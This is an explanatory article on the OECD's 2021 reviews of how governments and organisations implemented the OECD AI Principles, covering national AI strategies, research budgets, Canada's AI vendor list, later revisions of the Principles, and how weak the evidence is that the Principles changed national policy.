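# The OECD's 2021 reviews of how countries put its AI Principles into practice

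## What did the OECD set out to review in 2021, and why?

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the OECD AI Principles, ten principles on how to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In June 2021 the OECD published two papers on putting them into practice. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021; "the policies report") surveyed what national governments were doing. *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (OECD, 2021; "the tools report") set out a scheme for describing the software, guidelines and training material that organisations can use to make their AI systems trustworthy.

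### A standard without legal force

The OECD was founded in 1961 and now has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. Its governing body, the Council, can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The AI Principles are part of a Recommendation.

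A Recommendation creates an expectation that adherents, the governments that have formally signed up, will implement it. According to a note in the 2020 copy of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), such texts have "great moral force". Adherents should do "their utmost" to implement them in full, and members that do not intend to do so usually abstain. The current copy has a milder note, which describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment" and says adherents will do "their best". Under either wording, an adherent that does nothing breaks no law. Any pressure to act has to come from other governments and its own public, and they first need to know what it has done. This is a good part of the case for publishing reviews.

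The OECD took about a year to draft the AI Principles. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where government delegates handle digital matters, agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Dubai. The committee approved a draft in March 2019, and the OECD Council adopted it at a ministerial meeting on 22 May.

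All 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD signed up to the AI Principles, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD announcement in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The tools report lists the same 42 countries as 37 members and five others, because Colombia joined the OECD in 2020. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Osaka and welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. This took the ideas to governments outside the 42, including China's and Russia's.

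### The ten Principles

The Principles come in two groups of five. The short explanations here follow the 2019 wording, which was in force when the two papers came out.

The values-based principles describe what trustworthy AI should be like. They are relevant to all "stakeholders", meaning everyone involved in AI or affected by it, but most of the duties fall on "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in building, deploying or running a system.

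- 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards results that are good for humans and the planet, such as less inequality, wider inclusion and a protected natural environment.
- 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values for as long as a system exists. Privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights all come under this heading. They should also build in safeguards, for instance the capacity for a human to decide.
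- 1.3 Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand its results. Those whom a result harms should get enough plain information to challenge it.
- 1.4 Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions. AI actors should keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind it ("traceability") and manage its risks at every phase.
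- 1.5 Accountability: AI actors answer for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, each according to its role.

The recommendations to governments concern public policy.

- 2.1 Investing in AI research and development: governments should consider long-term public funding and encourage private funding, both for research and for open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
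- 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI: developers need access to technology, infrastructure and shared knowledge. One suggested means is the data trust, an arrangement in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others.
- 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI: governments should ease the path from research to use, for example with controlled settings for testing new systems, and should review the rules that already apply to AI.
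- 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation: workers need skills, training throughout their careers and support if AI displaces them.
- 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI: governments should share knowledge, promote global technical standards, and develop comparable metrics with which to assess progress on the Principles themselves.

This wording gives governments a lot of discretion. Three of the five recommendations (2.1, 2.2 and 2.3) contain measures that governments "should consider", and "as appropriate" appears throughout. A government that studied data trusts and decided against them has arguably followed 2.2 on that point. It would be hard to set a minimum standard for compliance with a text like this, and Galindo-Romero and colleagues looked for challenges and good practices rather than grading countries.

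### Who reviewed what

The policies report covers the Principles' five recommendations to governments and is mainly for national policy makers. The tools report covers the five values-based principles and is mainly for AI actors. This split makes some sense, because a survey of national policies will show when a ministry funds research or sets up a training scheme. Whether a bank can explain why its system refused a loan depends much more on what its engineers and managers do, and on the methods available to them, than on government policy.

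The division between the two reports is not exact. The policies report has a long part on regulation for trustworthy AI, and regulation is one way for a state to make others follow the values-based principles. The summary of the tools report describes a planned database to help with fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. It leaves out Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, although the working group's mission covered all five principles. It is not obvious what a software toolkit for inclusive growth would look like. The papers cover policies and tools respectively, and neither inspects AI systems in use.

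Experts outside the OECD's permanent staff did much of the work. In February 2020 the OECD launched the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), a website with a live database of national AI policies, and the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal group from government, business, academia and civil society. At the time, ONE AI had three working groups. The groups on national AI policies and on implementing trustworthy AI prepared the 2021 papers. The third worked on a way to classify AI systems, which the OECD launched as a separate framework in February 2022.

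András Hlács, a vice chair of CDEP, and Michael Sellitto, deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centred AI, co-chaired the group on national policies. The group heard case studies at online meetings, roughly one a month from June 2020, and drew on the OECD.AI database, which the OECD runs with the European Commission. It also looked beyond the countries that had adhered to the Principles. The database held policies from more than 60 countries, and one guest speaker came from a research centre of China's Ministry of Science and Technology.

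The group on trustworthy AI had three co-chairs: Adam Murray, who chaired ONE AI and was a United States delegate to CDEP; Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft; and Barry O'Brien of IBM. CDEP approved both papers on 15 April 2021. (The dates in the tools report do not quite fit together, since its foreword has the working group agreeing on the draft on 5 May, three weeks after the committee's approval.)

Government delegates sat on the committee that approved the policies report, and several delegations had commented on drafts and supplied amendments about their own countries. Two of the three chairs of the tools group worked for companies whose toolkits appear among its examples. This involvement is normal at the OECD, where governments review one another and business is regularly represented, and it gave the authors access to people who knew the policies and tools well. But the reviews were not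 outside audits, so readers should expect to learn more about what countries and companies have started than about what has failed.

### The duty behind the work

The last clause of the 2019 Recommendation instructed CDEP to continue its work on AI, including on measurement; develop practical guidance on implementation, with a first progress report to the Council by the end of 2019; provide a forum where countries could exchange information; and monitor implementation, reporting to the Council "no later than five years following its adoption and regularly thereafter". The first monitoring report was therefore due by May 2024.

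OECD.AI and ONE AI addressed the third instruction. The tools report mostly addressed the second, by giving practical guidance. The policies report addressed both the second and the fourth, and its abstract describes it as the first report on the state of implementation of the recommendations to governments. It was published less than halfway through the five years, when many national strategies were new or still in draft, so plans and structures were far easier to record than results.

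The OECD's timeline lists a progress report to ministers in October 2021. The five-year report, delivered to the Council in April 2024, lists the policies report and a 2023 successor as the two earlier reports on implementation (OECD, 2024). The duty to report continues in a looser form. The committee, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, must now report within five years of the latest revision, by May 2029, and at least once every ten years after that. The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), created in 2022, does the detailed work. The OECD had used the same abbreviation for its 2018 expert group.

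### How the text has changed since

The 2021 papers are based on an earlier version of the Principles than the one now in force. The OECD has since twice amended its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the Principles.

The OECD Council first revised the Recommendation on 8 November 2023, changing only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition described a machine-based system that could make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a given set of "human-defined objectives". Under the new definition, the objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs now include "content", and the definition allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment. The OECD presents the addition of "content" as a clarification that the Recommendation already applied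 to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Still, the 2021 papers were written before such systems were widely used, and the definition they relied on did not mention content, the main output of these systems.

The second revision, of 3 May 2024, reached into the Principles themselves. Principle 1.2 has a new heading, which puts respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values first and names fairness and privacy as parts of it. The principle now also covers misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, as well as the risks of misuse. Under 1.4, people must be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. Principle 1.1 gained an explicit mention of environmental sustainability. Under 1.3, AI actors should now give information about a system's capabilities and limitations and, where feasible, plain information on the data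 and logic behind a result, so that those affected can understand it. In 2019 the demand for plain information had belonged to the right to challenge a result. (Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, describe this last change the other way round, but the two official texts are clear.)

The most important change for comparing 2021 with later years is that the Council moved traceability and risk management from 1.4 (robustness) to 1.5 (accountability), and added labour and intellectual property rights to the risks that AI actors should address. A risk-assessment method that counted towards robustness in 2021 would now count towards accountability. Giardini and Fritz, who match 74 types of regulatory requirement to the values-based principles, had to redo their matching. The share under accountability rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent of the total, and by 16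 percent in Canada and the United States, though no country had changed a law. A rise in "accountability" between an old count and a new one may therefore reflect only the revised principles.

The recommendations to governments changed less. Recommendation 2.1 now includes open-source tools as well as open datasets, 2.2 describes the ecosystem as "inclusive", and 2.4 mentions social protection for displaced workers. The main addition, in 2.3, is that governments should work together to make their different AI rules compatible. On the whole, the policies report still matches the current headings well, but the tools report matches them less closely.

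The number of adherents has also grown. The 2020 copy of the Recommendation lists 44, the original 42 plus Malta and Ukraine. By December 2023 there were 46: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Union brought the total to 47, the figure the OECD (2024) gave when it announced the May revision. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts it as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD's membership, which makes 48 in total if the ten include the European Union. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in July 2026, and is probably out of date.

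## What did the 2021 report find governments doing?

By early 2021, many governments had a national AI strategy or were drafting one, and were funding research, data and training. They had made far fewer binding rules. The OECD.AI database, one of the main sources for Galindo-Romero and colleagues, held more than 600 strategies and other policy initiatives at the time.

### Strategies and who runs them

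Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first countries with a national AI strategy, around 2017. Denmark, France, Germany, Korea, Russia and the United States followed in 2018 and 2019. Bulgaria, Egypt, Hungary, Poland and Spain published theirs in 2020 and Brazil in 2021, while Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Turkey were still consulting on theirs or drafting them.

These dates depend on what counts as a strategy. The United Kingdom appears among the pioneers, yet in January 2021 its AI Council, an independent advisory committee, was still recommending that the country adopt a national AI strategy. The United States had a plan for AI research in 2016, but Galindo-Romero and colleagues date its strategy to a 2019 executive order. The chronology shows that many plans appeared within about four years, but it is a poor guide to which countries were ahead.

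Most strategies set an aim and then list actions. The aims quoted in the policies report are largely about economic position. China wanted to be a global centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a recognised mark of quality.

Since AI touches the work of most ministries, someone has to co-ordinate them. Governments did this in four ways:

- They put an existing ministry in charge. Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications wrote the country's strategy.
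- They created a new co-ordinating body, such as Singapore's National AI Office.
- They appointed a group of experts to advise them, such as Spain's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council.
- They took advice from a body for oversight or data ethics, such as New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group.

A country can use several of these models at once. The United Kingdom, for example, had an Office for AI, the AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. At least ten countries had divided the co-ordination of AI policy among two or more ministries, which then had to co-ordinate with each other. Lynne Parker, who headed the new National AI Initiative Office in the United States, told the working group that support from the president and Congress had been a key driver of progress, and that co-ordinating the federal agencies was a challenge. The policies report doesn't compare how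 well the four models worked, so it offers governments little advice on which to choose.

Governments usually consulted experts on their AI strategies, and some also asked the public. Chile is the fullest example. Between February 2020 and January 2021, during social unrest and then the pandemic, its government held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars with over 7,000 attendees. Any group could also organise its own workshop and send in the results. The officials wanted to collect views for the strategy and to teach people about AI. The attendance figure is better evidence that they taught people than that they collected useful views. The account comes from two of the officials involved and gives no example of a public comment that changed the draft strategy.

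### From guidelines to bans

Most governments began with soft law, which carries no legal penalty for organisations that ignore it. Australia had an AI Ethics Framework, and Singapore had a Model AI Governance Framework for companies in any sector. In New Zealand, 26 government agencies had signed an Algorithm Charter on their own use of algorithms. Some legislators already thought this approach too weak. In December 2020 a committee of the British House of Lords warned that self-regulation alone would not secure public trust.

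Some governments went further and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with a temporary exemption from certain rules. The company learns whether its product works under realistic conditions, and the regulator learns which rules need changing. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have copied the model. Korea's sandbox, which dates from 2019, grants time-limited waivers. Colombia was planning both sandboxes and "beaches", which would have less oversight. Many of these schemes are also open to products that don't use AI, so the number of sandboxes is a poor measure of how much AI regulators have tested.

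Some governments had binding rules for particular uses of AI. Since June 2017, Germany had allowed drivers to hand over control to automated driving systems on public roads, and the Danish Road Directorate had issued a binding guide on driverless cars. Bans were rarer. Belgium had adopted resolutions to prohibit its armed forces from using lethal autonomous weapons. For its other main example, facial recognition in the United States, the report cites only a "willingness" of federal and state governments to regulate how public bodies use it.

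Galindo-Romero and colleagues write that in January 2021 there were "no mandatory governance instruments to regulate AI systems specifically". Taken literally, this conflicts with their own examples. Russia had issued a regulation on testing highly automated vehicles in 2018, and in 2020 it passed a law on experimental regulation for AI in Moscow. In December 2020 a US executive order directed federal agencies to draw up inventories of their AI uses. The Moscow law has AI as its subject, although its purpose was to make development easier, whereas the German and Danish rules arguably regulate vehicles and only incidentally AI. Other examples are weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration was only considering rules for medical AI, and New York City had "introduced" a regulation on automated hiring tools, which may mean only that a bill had been proposed.

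The claim is defensible in a narrower form: no country had a general law on AI that applied across sectors. The European Commission proposed one on 21 April 2021, six days after the OECD committee had approved the policies report. (The authors added the proposal before publication, but left in an earlier sentence that still expects it.)

That proposal became the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission, in *AI Act*, describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The first bans have applied since February 2025 and most of the other rules since August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to systems such as software that sorts job applications, and from August 2028 to AI built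 into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the delay as little more than buying time.

### Money for research

On research (Recommendation 2.1), governments funded institutes, linked existing ones into networks and favoured certain sectors, most often health care and transport. Canada paid for three AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Germany instead built a network from 26 existing institutions, because the people it consulted advised against creating new ones. Japan's network connected more than 100 universities and institutes.

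Galindo-Romero and colleagues found that yearly public budgets for AI ranged from under USD 1 million each in Greece, Lithuania and Portugal to over USD 2 billion in the United States. Japan's budget was around USD 1 billion, and Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom each had around USD 500 million. They warn that there are "no official or comparable estimates" of public investment in AI research outside defence. Many countries do not publish a yearly amount, and defence ministries keep theirs secret.

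The figures for US spending differ even within the policies report. The executive summary says the United States has spent "USD 1 billion or more" a year on non-defence AI research since 2020, while the main text gives a figure of more than USD 2 billion. Both can be true, because "or more" sets no upper limit. The larger figure may also include AI spending other than research, but the report does not explain the difference. A third passage says the US National AI Initiative Act authorised USD 4.79 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years, USD 1.15 billion for the Department of Energy and USD 390 million for the standards institute NIST. If the five years apply to all three, the total is about USD 1.3 billion a year, which is closer to the lower figure, although other agencies also fund research.

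Spain's figure has a similar problem. Its strategy planned EUR 600 million for 2021 to 2023, or EUR 200 million a year, well short of USD 500 million. The budgets are probably good enough to show that the United States spent far more than Portugal, but they can't show whether Spain spent as much as Korea.

### A case: Canada's list of AI vendors

Governments also support AI by buying it, and the policies report treats public procurement as part of Recommendation 2.1. Ordinary procurement suits AI less well than it suits products a buyer can specify in advance, because developers usually build an AI system by trying something out and revising it.

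Canada created a list of AI suppliers that the government had checked beforehand. It asked industry for information in June 2018 and invited suppliers to apply that September, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2019). Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* reports 87 responses, 74 of which led to a place on the list. The government published the list on 15 January 2019. Suppliers had to demonstrate competence in AI ethics and in implementing systems, and access to talent, according to the OECD's database entry on the scheme. A department that wanted an AI system could then seek bids from firms on the list. The government hoped that this would be quicker and that lower bidding costs would attract smaller companies.

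The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees how Canadian departments are run, had meanwhile written a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Its core is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a method for calculating the risks of a particular system, whereas the list dealt with the seller.

In June 2020 Ashley Casovan, head of the organisation AI Global, told the OECD working group that the list was not yet widely used. It had more than 90 companies by the time of the policies report. Casovan's main explanation was that departments did not have to use the list, and are unlikely to take up a new procurement programme that is optional. The process was also complex and needed to fit better with departments' existing procurement practices. Casovan wanted clear guidance on which systems should go through it, with possible exceptions for those that cannot harm people. Casovan also wanted the programme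 to state its main aim plainly, and thought that aim should be to help departments get the systems they need.

Galindo-Romero and colleagues conclude that governments should embed new AI policies in existing governance structures. This is sensible, and Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) similarly recommends that governments settle their approach to governance, data and transparency long before any particular purchase. But the lesson covers only part of Casovan's diagnosis. It leaves out that the list was optional, so departments could have ignored it just as easily if it had been well integrated.

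The evidence is also thin. It consists of one expert's judgement, made less than a year after the first contract in July 2019, with no count of contracts and no comparison with ordinary procurement. The list later grew to 145 suppliers, according to the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*, which names nine departments that have bought through it, including Health Canada and Transport Canada. CanadaBuys' tender notice for new suppliers, *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*, was still open in 2026. This looks more like a slow start than a failure, but it is hard to be sure without the number or value of the contracts.

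Another objection is that buyers and the public may read too much into a company's place on the list. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, a witness said that the list included Palantir, a data analytics company. Citing a 2020 Amnesty report, the witness accused Palantir of helping the US government plan mass arrests and the separation of children from their parents. On this view, the list made Palantir look like a responsible AI company even though its work elsewhere was irresponsible. Casovan's proposals would get more departments to use the list but would not address this criticism.

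### Data and computing power

Under Recommendation 2.2, governments had done the most work on data. In a 2019 OECD survey of digital government, every responding country had a website for open government data, and 88% required public data to be open by default. Some governments were also working with data beyond their own records. Korea was building the Data Dam, a platform for public and private data that involved more than 2,000 organisations, and the European Union was planning shared data spaces. The United Kingdom had run three pilot projects on data trusts. Several countries with less widely spoken languages, including Denmark, Hungary and Norway, were funding language resources so that AI would work in languages such as Danish and Sami as well as English.

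Developers also need computing power, which is expensive. The European Union and individual European countries had set up a EUR 1 billion programme for supercomputers, and Japan had launched its Fugaku machine in 2020. In the United States, the Department of Energy was building one called Frontier. But nobody could say how much computing capacity for AI each country had, so a government could announce a new supercomputer without knowing whether it closed a gap. Galindo-Romero and colleagues describe the subject as "comparatively overlooked", and the OECD only created a task force in early 2021 to work out how to measure that capacity.

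### Business and skills

Besides sandboxes, Recommendation 2.3 led to three kinds of help for companies. The first was money. The United Kingdom, for example, offered a 12% tax credit for AI research and development. Governments also brought firms and researchers together. Canada did this through five "superclusters", including one for AI in supply chains, at a total cost of CAD 950 million. Finally, governments advised small firms, which often lack the staff and data to use AI. Germany had more than 50 AI coaches in 2019, and Korea's AI Open Innovation Hub gave small companies data, algorithms and computing time. Edward Teather of the UK Office for AI said that the United Kingdom lacked regular market data on AI. Without figures on how quickly different sectors adopt AI, a ministry cannot easily tell whether its help made a difference.

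On skills (Recommendation 2.4), education was a priority in every national strategy. Korea had created or expanded AI departments at 45 universities, with room for 4,761 students. The United Kingdom was funding at least 2,500 places on conversion courses for graduates, and Belgium and others planned easier immigration for AI specialists. Finland aimed at everyone. It offered a free online course, *Elements of AI*, with the initial goal of training 1% of the population, and attracted over 100,000 participants, about twice as many as planned. (The figure counts participants, which is not the same as people who finished the course.)

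Governments had done much less for workers whose jobs AI might change or eliminate. Galindo-Romero and colleagues found measures for the wider labour market "at a very early stage of development". Most of their examples are plans to monitor changes. Germany's labour ministry had opened an observatory on AI at work in March 2020, Poland planned one, and the Czech Republic intended to monitor the effects of technology on jobs. Korea had a more practical measure, an AI service that matched people with vacancies and helped 2,666 of them into a job in the second quarter of 2019. Anna Byhovskaya, who represented trade unions in the working group, wanted governments to deal with software that manages or recruits workers and with the discrimination it can cause. Training courses address neither problem.

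### International co-operation

Governments were already working together on AI research, often in small groups. France, Germany and Japan had agreed on three years of joint projects, and the United Kingdom and the United States had signed a declaration on co-operation. Others used trade agreements, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, which includes a commitment to promote safe and responsible AI. The African Union and the Arab League each had a working group to produce a common strategy.

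The largest new body was the Global Partnership on AI, conceived by Canada and France. It began in June 2020 with 15 members, including India and the European Union. It brings experts together for research and pilot projects, and the OECD hosts its secretariat. UNESCO was preparing a recommendation on the ethics of AI for adoption in November 2021, and the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank were advising poorer countries.

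Galindo-Romero and colleagues describe each of these organisations and mention a planned joint website, GlobalPolicy.ai, for sharing information about the different initiatives. They do not discuss where the work overlaps or what a government should do if two sets of guidance conflict. Most of the organisations produced advice, research or voluntary principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was instead considering a convention that would bind the states that joined it. One of its working groups started on proposals for the legal text in January 2021.

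## Can the reviews show that the Principles changed national policy?

The reviews mostly cannot show that the Principles changed national policy. They show that governments have many policies that fit the Principles, but a policy can fit a Principle without having been influenced by it. The best evidence of influence comes from laws and strategies whose drafters borrowed from the OECD, and most of that evidence dates from after 2021.

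### How the OECD gathered its evidence

Galindo-Romero and colleagues took much of their material from 90-minute online meetings of the working group on national AI policies. They count 24 case studies at ten meetings, although their list has 27 presentations. The difference probably comes from the tenth meeting, whose three presentations took place on 11 May 2021, almost a month after the OECD committee approved the report.

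People who worked for a government or the European Commission gave 13 of the 24 earlier presentations, generally about the policies of their own country or institution. OECD staff gave three, and the rest came from companies, universities and other organisations, including a trade union body. Yoichi Iida presented Japan's policy while chairing the committee that later approved the report, and the report acknowledges support from Iida's ministry.

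Some speakers were frank about problems, as Casovan was about Canada's vendor list. But the meetings were not designed to trace the Principles' influence, and none of the presentation titles mentions the Principles.

The other main source was the OECD.AI database. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each government to fill in a structured survey on that government's AI policies, with fields such as description, budget and target group. The contact points decide what to enter. OECD staff have acknowledged that some contact points report everything their country does while others report much less, and that they may not have current information from every agency.

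An entry in such a database can show that a policy exists, and readers can judge which Principle it fits. Showing that the Principle caused the policy would require more evidence, such as a draft that officials changed after reading the OECD text, or a comparison with similar countries that had not signed up. Showing that the policy worked would require an evaluation that compares its results with what would have happened without it. The policies report contains almost no evidence of either kind.

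### An outside check of the database

Some reported policies may not even exist. Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, compared the OECD's policy database with national sources in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In August 2022, the database held 814 entries from 61 countries and the European Union. About 30 were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Some of the information was wrong or out of date, and some links did not work. In some cases, Aaronson could find no evidence that the government had done what it reported, such as holding a public consultation.

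Other entries had little to do with AI. Portugal had listed Simplex, a programme to simplify administrative procedures, but Aaronson saw no mention of AI in it.

Aaronson also found that only 5% of the entries had a word such as "trustworthy", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title, and suggested that few initiatives were directly about trust. Counting title words is a weak measure, as Aaronson partly concedes. It misses Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is almost entirely about trust. The OECD classified entries by theme instead, and put 170 of them under the values-based principles.

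These faults matter more for the totals than for the best-known examples. Germany clearly has an AI strategy, but a count such as "more than 600 policy initiatives" gives only a rough idea of how much governments were doing.

### Dates and membership

If the Principles had led governments to adopt these policies, the policies should have come after the Principles, and adherents should have more of them than other countries. But several national strategies came before the Principles. Canada, Finland and China adopted theirs in 2017, two years earlier, and France and Germany did so in 2018.

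The Principles could still have influenced later versions of national strategies. Germany, for instance, updated its strategy in December 2020, but Galindo-Romero and colleagues explain the update as a response to the pandemic, environmental protection and other current priorities, without mentioning the Principles.

Aaronson found some much older programmes in the database: an Italian supercomputing consortium from 1969, a Belgian microelectronics centre from 1984 and an Australian research funding scheme from 1991. The OECD's 2024 report to its Council also gives a 2016 French law on the transparency of algorithms that public bodies use as an example for Principle 1.3. It compares the "few countries" that had strategies in 2017 with the 41 adherents that had one by January 2024. That comparison starts two years before the Principles, so some of the growth cannot be due to them.

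National policies may also have influenced the Principles. Government experts helped to draft the Principles in 2018 and 2019, when several countries already had strategies that funded research, opened up data and trained workers. The recommendations to governments cover much the same measures, so existing policies were likely to fit them.

Comparing countries that signed up to the Principles with those that did not doesn't show an effect either. Bulgaria had not signed up but published a national strategy in 2020. Switzerland had signed up but did not intend to publish one, according to a table in the policies report. Switzerland broke no commitment, because the Recommendation does not ask for a national strategy. For the same reason, the number of strategies, the figure the OECD cites most prominently, is a doubtful measure of implementation.

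The database contains more policies from adherents. Of its 1,020 entries in January 2024, 850 came from the 46 adherents and the European Union, or about 18 each. The other 23 jurisdictions had about seven each. This may mean that adherents do more, but the gap could easily reflect differences in reporting, because most adherents are rich countries with large administrations and, as OECD members, are used to answering its surveys.

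Countries that have not adhered to the Principles are also a poor comparison, because some of them know the Principles well. China and India, for example, belong to the G20, which has its own version of the text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of countries with formal AI strategies is still growing, particularly among lower-income economies, few of which are adherents.

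The European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, in place since 2018, is another possible cause of policy changes in EU countries. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews how member states were carrying out the plan, based on a survey and interviews from 2024. It covers data, infrastructure, research, skills and support for firms, nearly the same areas as the OECD's recommendations to governments. If an EU country funds AI courses, the policy fits both the plan and the recommendations, so we can't tell from the fit which of them, if either, prompted it.

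### Where the OECD's influence is visible

The OECD's 2024 report has better evidence, though of varying strength. The clearest case is the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, which the European Union used in its AI Act and the Council of Europe used in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Comparing the texts shows shared wording that is too specific to be a coincidence. The definition also matters in practice because it helps determine which systems the law covers.

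Still, the definition is not one of the ten Principles, and a legislature can adopt it without accepting any of them. The OECD revised it in November 2023, when negotiations on the AI Act were nearly over, so the OECD and the EU's negotiators may well have influenced each other.

NIST, the US standards institute, also uses the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework. The scheme is one of the follow-up projects to the Principles. Its use shows that another expert body found the OECD's work useful, but it is weaker evidence that the Principles themselves had influence.

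Several governments told the OECD that they had used the Principles directly:

- Korea incorporated them into its national strategy, its ethical standards for AI and its plan for trustworthy AI.
- Italy and Türkiye built them into their national strategies, and Lithuania included some of them.
- Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector.
- Mexico referred to them in recommendations on how AI systems should process personal data.

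These statements are plausible, and Korea's is fairly specific, but they come from governments describing their own compliance with a standard they had signed. The OECD does not identify a passage or a budget that would have been different without the Principles. For the United Kingdom, it writes only that a government white paper "aligns directly" with them, which would also be true if British officials had reached the same views on their own.

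On this evidence, the Principles gave governments a common vocabulary and probably shaped some ethics guidelines and strategies. There is no comparable evidence that they led any government to spend more on research, computing or training, which were the main subjects of the policies report.

Independent comparisons of national rules with the Principles don't show whether the Principles changed policy either. Giardini and Fritz avoid one weakness of the OECD's method by working from the requirements in legal texts rather than from what governments choose to report. But they also measure how closely national rules match the Principles, so their figures changed when the OECD rearranged the Principles in 2024.

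### Whether governments checked their own results

A government could have learned whether its AI policies worked without knowing what inspired them, but by 2021 few had tried. Galindo-Romero and colleagues say that Canada, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission had published reports on their strategies, and that countries use such reports to highlight "milestones and accomplishments".

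Britain's report on the first year of its AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement with industry, lists new public bodies, fellowships and pilot projects. Germany's 2019 interim report gives more numbers, including counts of AI publications, patent applications and new start-ups. These are useful for following the field, but they would probably have risen in those years under almost any policy.

Canada went furthest in assessing the effects of its AI strategy. The research institute CIFAR, which runs the strategy, uses a matrix that separates what each activity produces from its short-term and long-term effects. According to the impact assessment CIFAR published in October 2020, the strategy's research chairs had helped recruit or keep 109 leading researchers. Foreign investment in information and communication technology had grown by 50% from 2017 to 2019, and enrolment in mathematics, computing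 and information science had grown by 26% since 2015/16, compared with 3% for all subjects.

The number of researchers is the most convincing of these results because the programme paid for their positions, although some of them might have stayed in Canada anyway. The other results are harder to credit to the strategy. The enrolment figures start more than a year before it existed, and the investment figures cover a much wider sector than AI. The assessment also mentions the Turing Award that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won with Yann LeCun in 2019, but that prize honoured research from long before 2017. CIFAR also ran the programme it was assessing.

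Colombia is the most relevant example because its government used the Principles as a checklist. One of its three monitoring tools was a plan that matched the government's actions to the OECD's recommendations, to monitor implementation and find good practices. Another, called SisCONPES, followed every line of action in the national strategy and reported progress and problems to the bodies in charge, above all the office of the president. The third was a dashboard that described the public sector's AI projects and the progress of each.

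Matching policies to the OECD's recommendations can help officials see where they have taken no action and decide whether to act. This would be a real, if modest, effect of the Principles. But Galindo-Romero and colleagues give no example of a gap that Colombia found and then filled, so the exercise shows only that the government could sort its policies under OECD headings. Colombia also had other advisers, including CAF, a Latin American development bank, which helped draft its ethical framework and led the design of its AI office.

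CIGI's figures suggest that serious evaluation was still very rare in 2022. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the initiatives in the database, but Aaronson found only four evaluations. Aaronson counted three more entries, which had material but no methodology, as evaluations in progress. Of the other 41, 27 had no link and 8 linked to an ordinary report. Aaronson judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent, and found no public sign that the OECD had used them to identify good practice.

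OECD staff replied that it might be too early to evaluate most national AI initiatives, because they dated from 2019 and 2020. This is a fair point about the strategies, and CAIDP, a research group on AI policy, had already reported from an earlier OECD survey of G20 countries that most initiatives were very recent. But it does not apply to the older programmes in the database. Aaronson objects that some governments had had decades to work out a method of evaluation.

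### The reports of 2023 and 2024

The OECD's next review, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On* (2023), had a wider scope, with examples for all ten Principles and more attention to AI-specific regulation. But its evidence still consisted of initiatives that countries had reported to the OECD by May 2023.

The 2024 report to the Council again relied on the database, and added a questionnaire that the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023. It repeatedly lists initiatives that fall under a Principle, rarely with any results, and then concludes that "evidence indicates progress" on that Principle.

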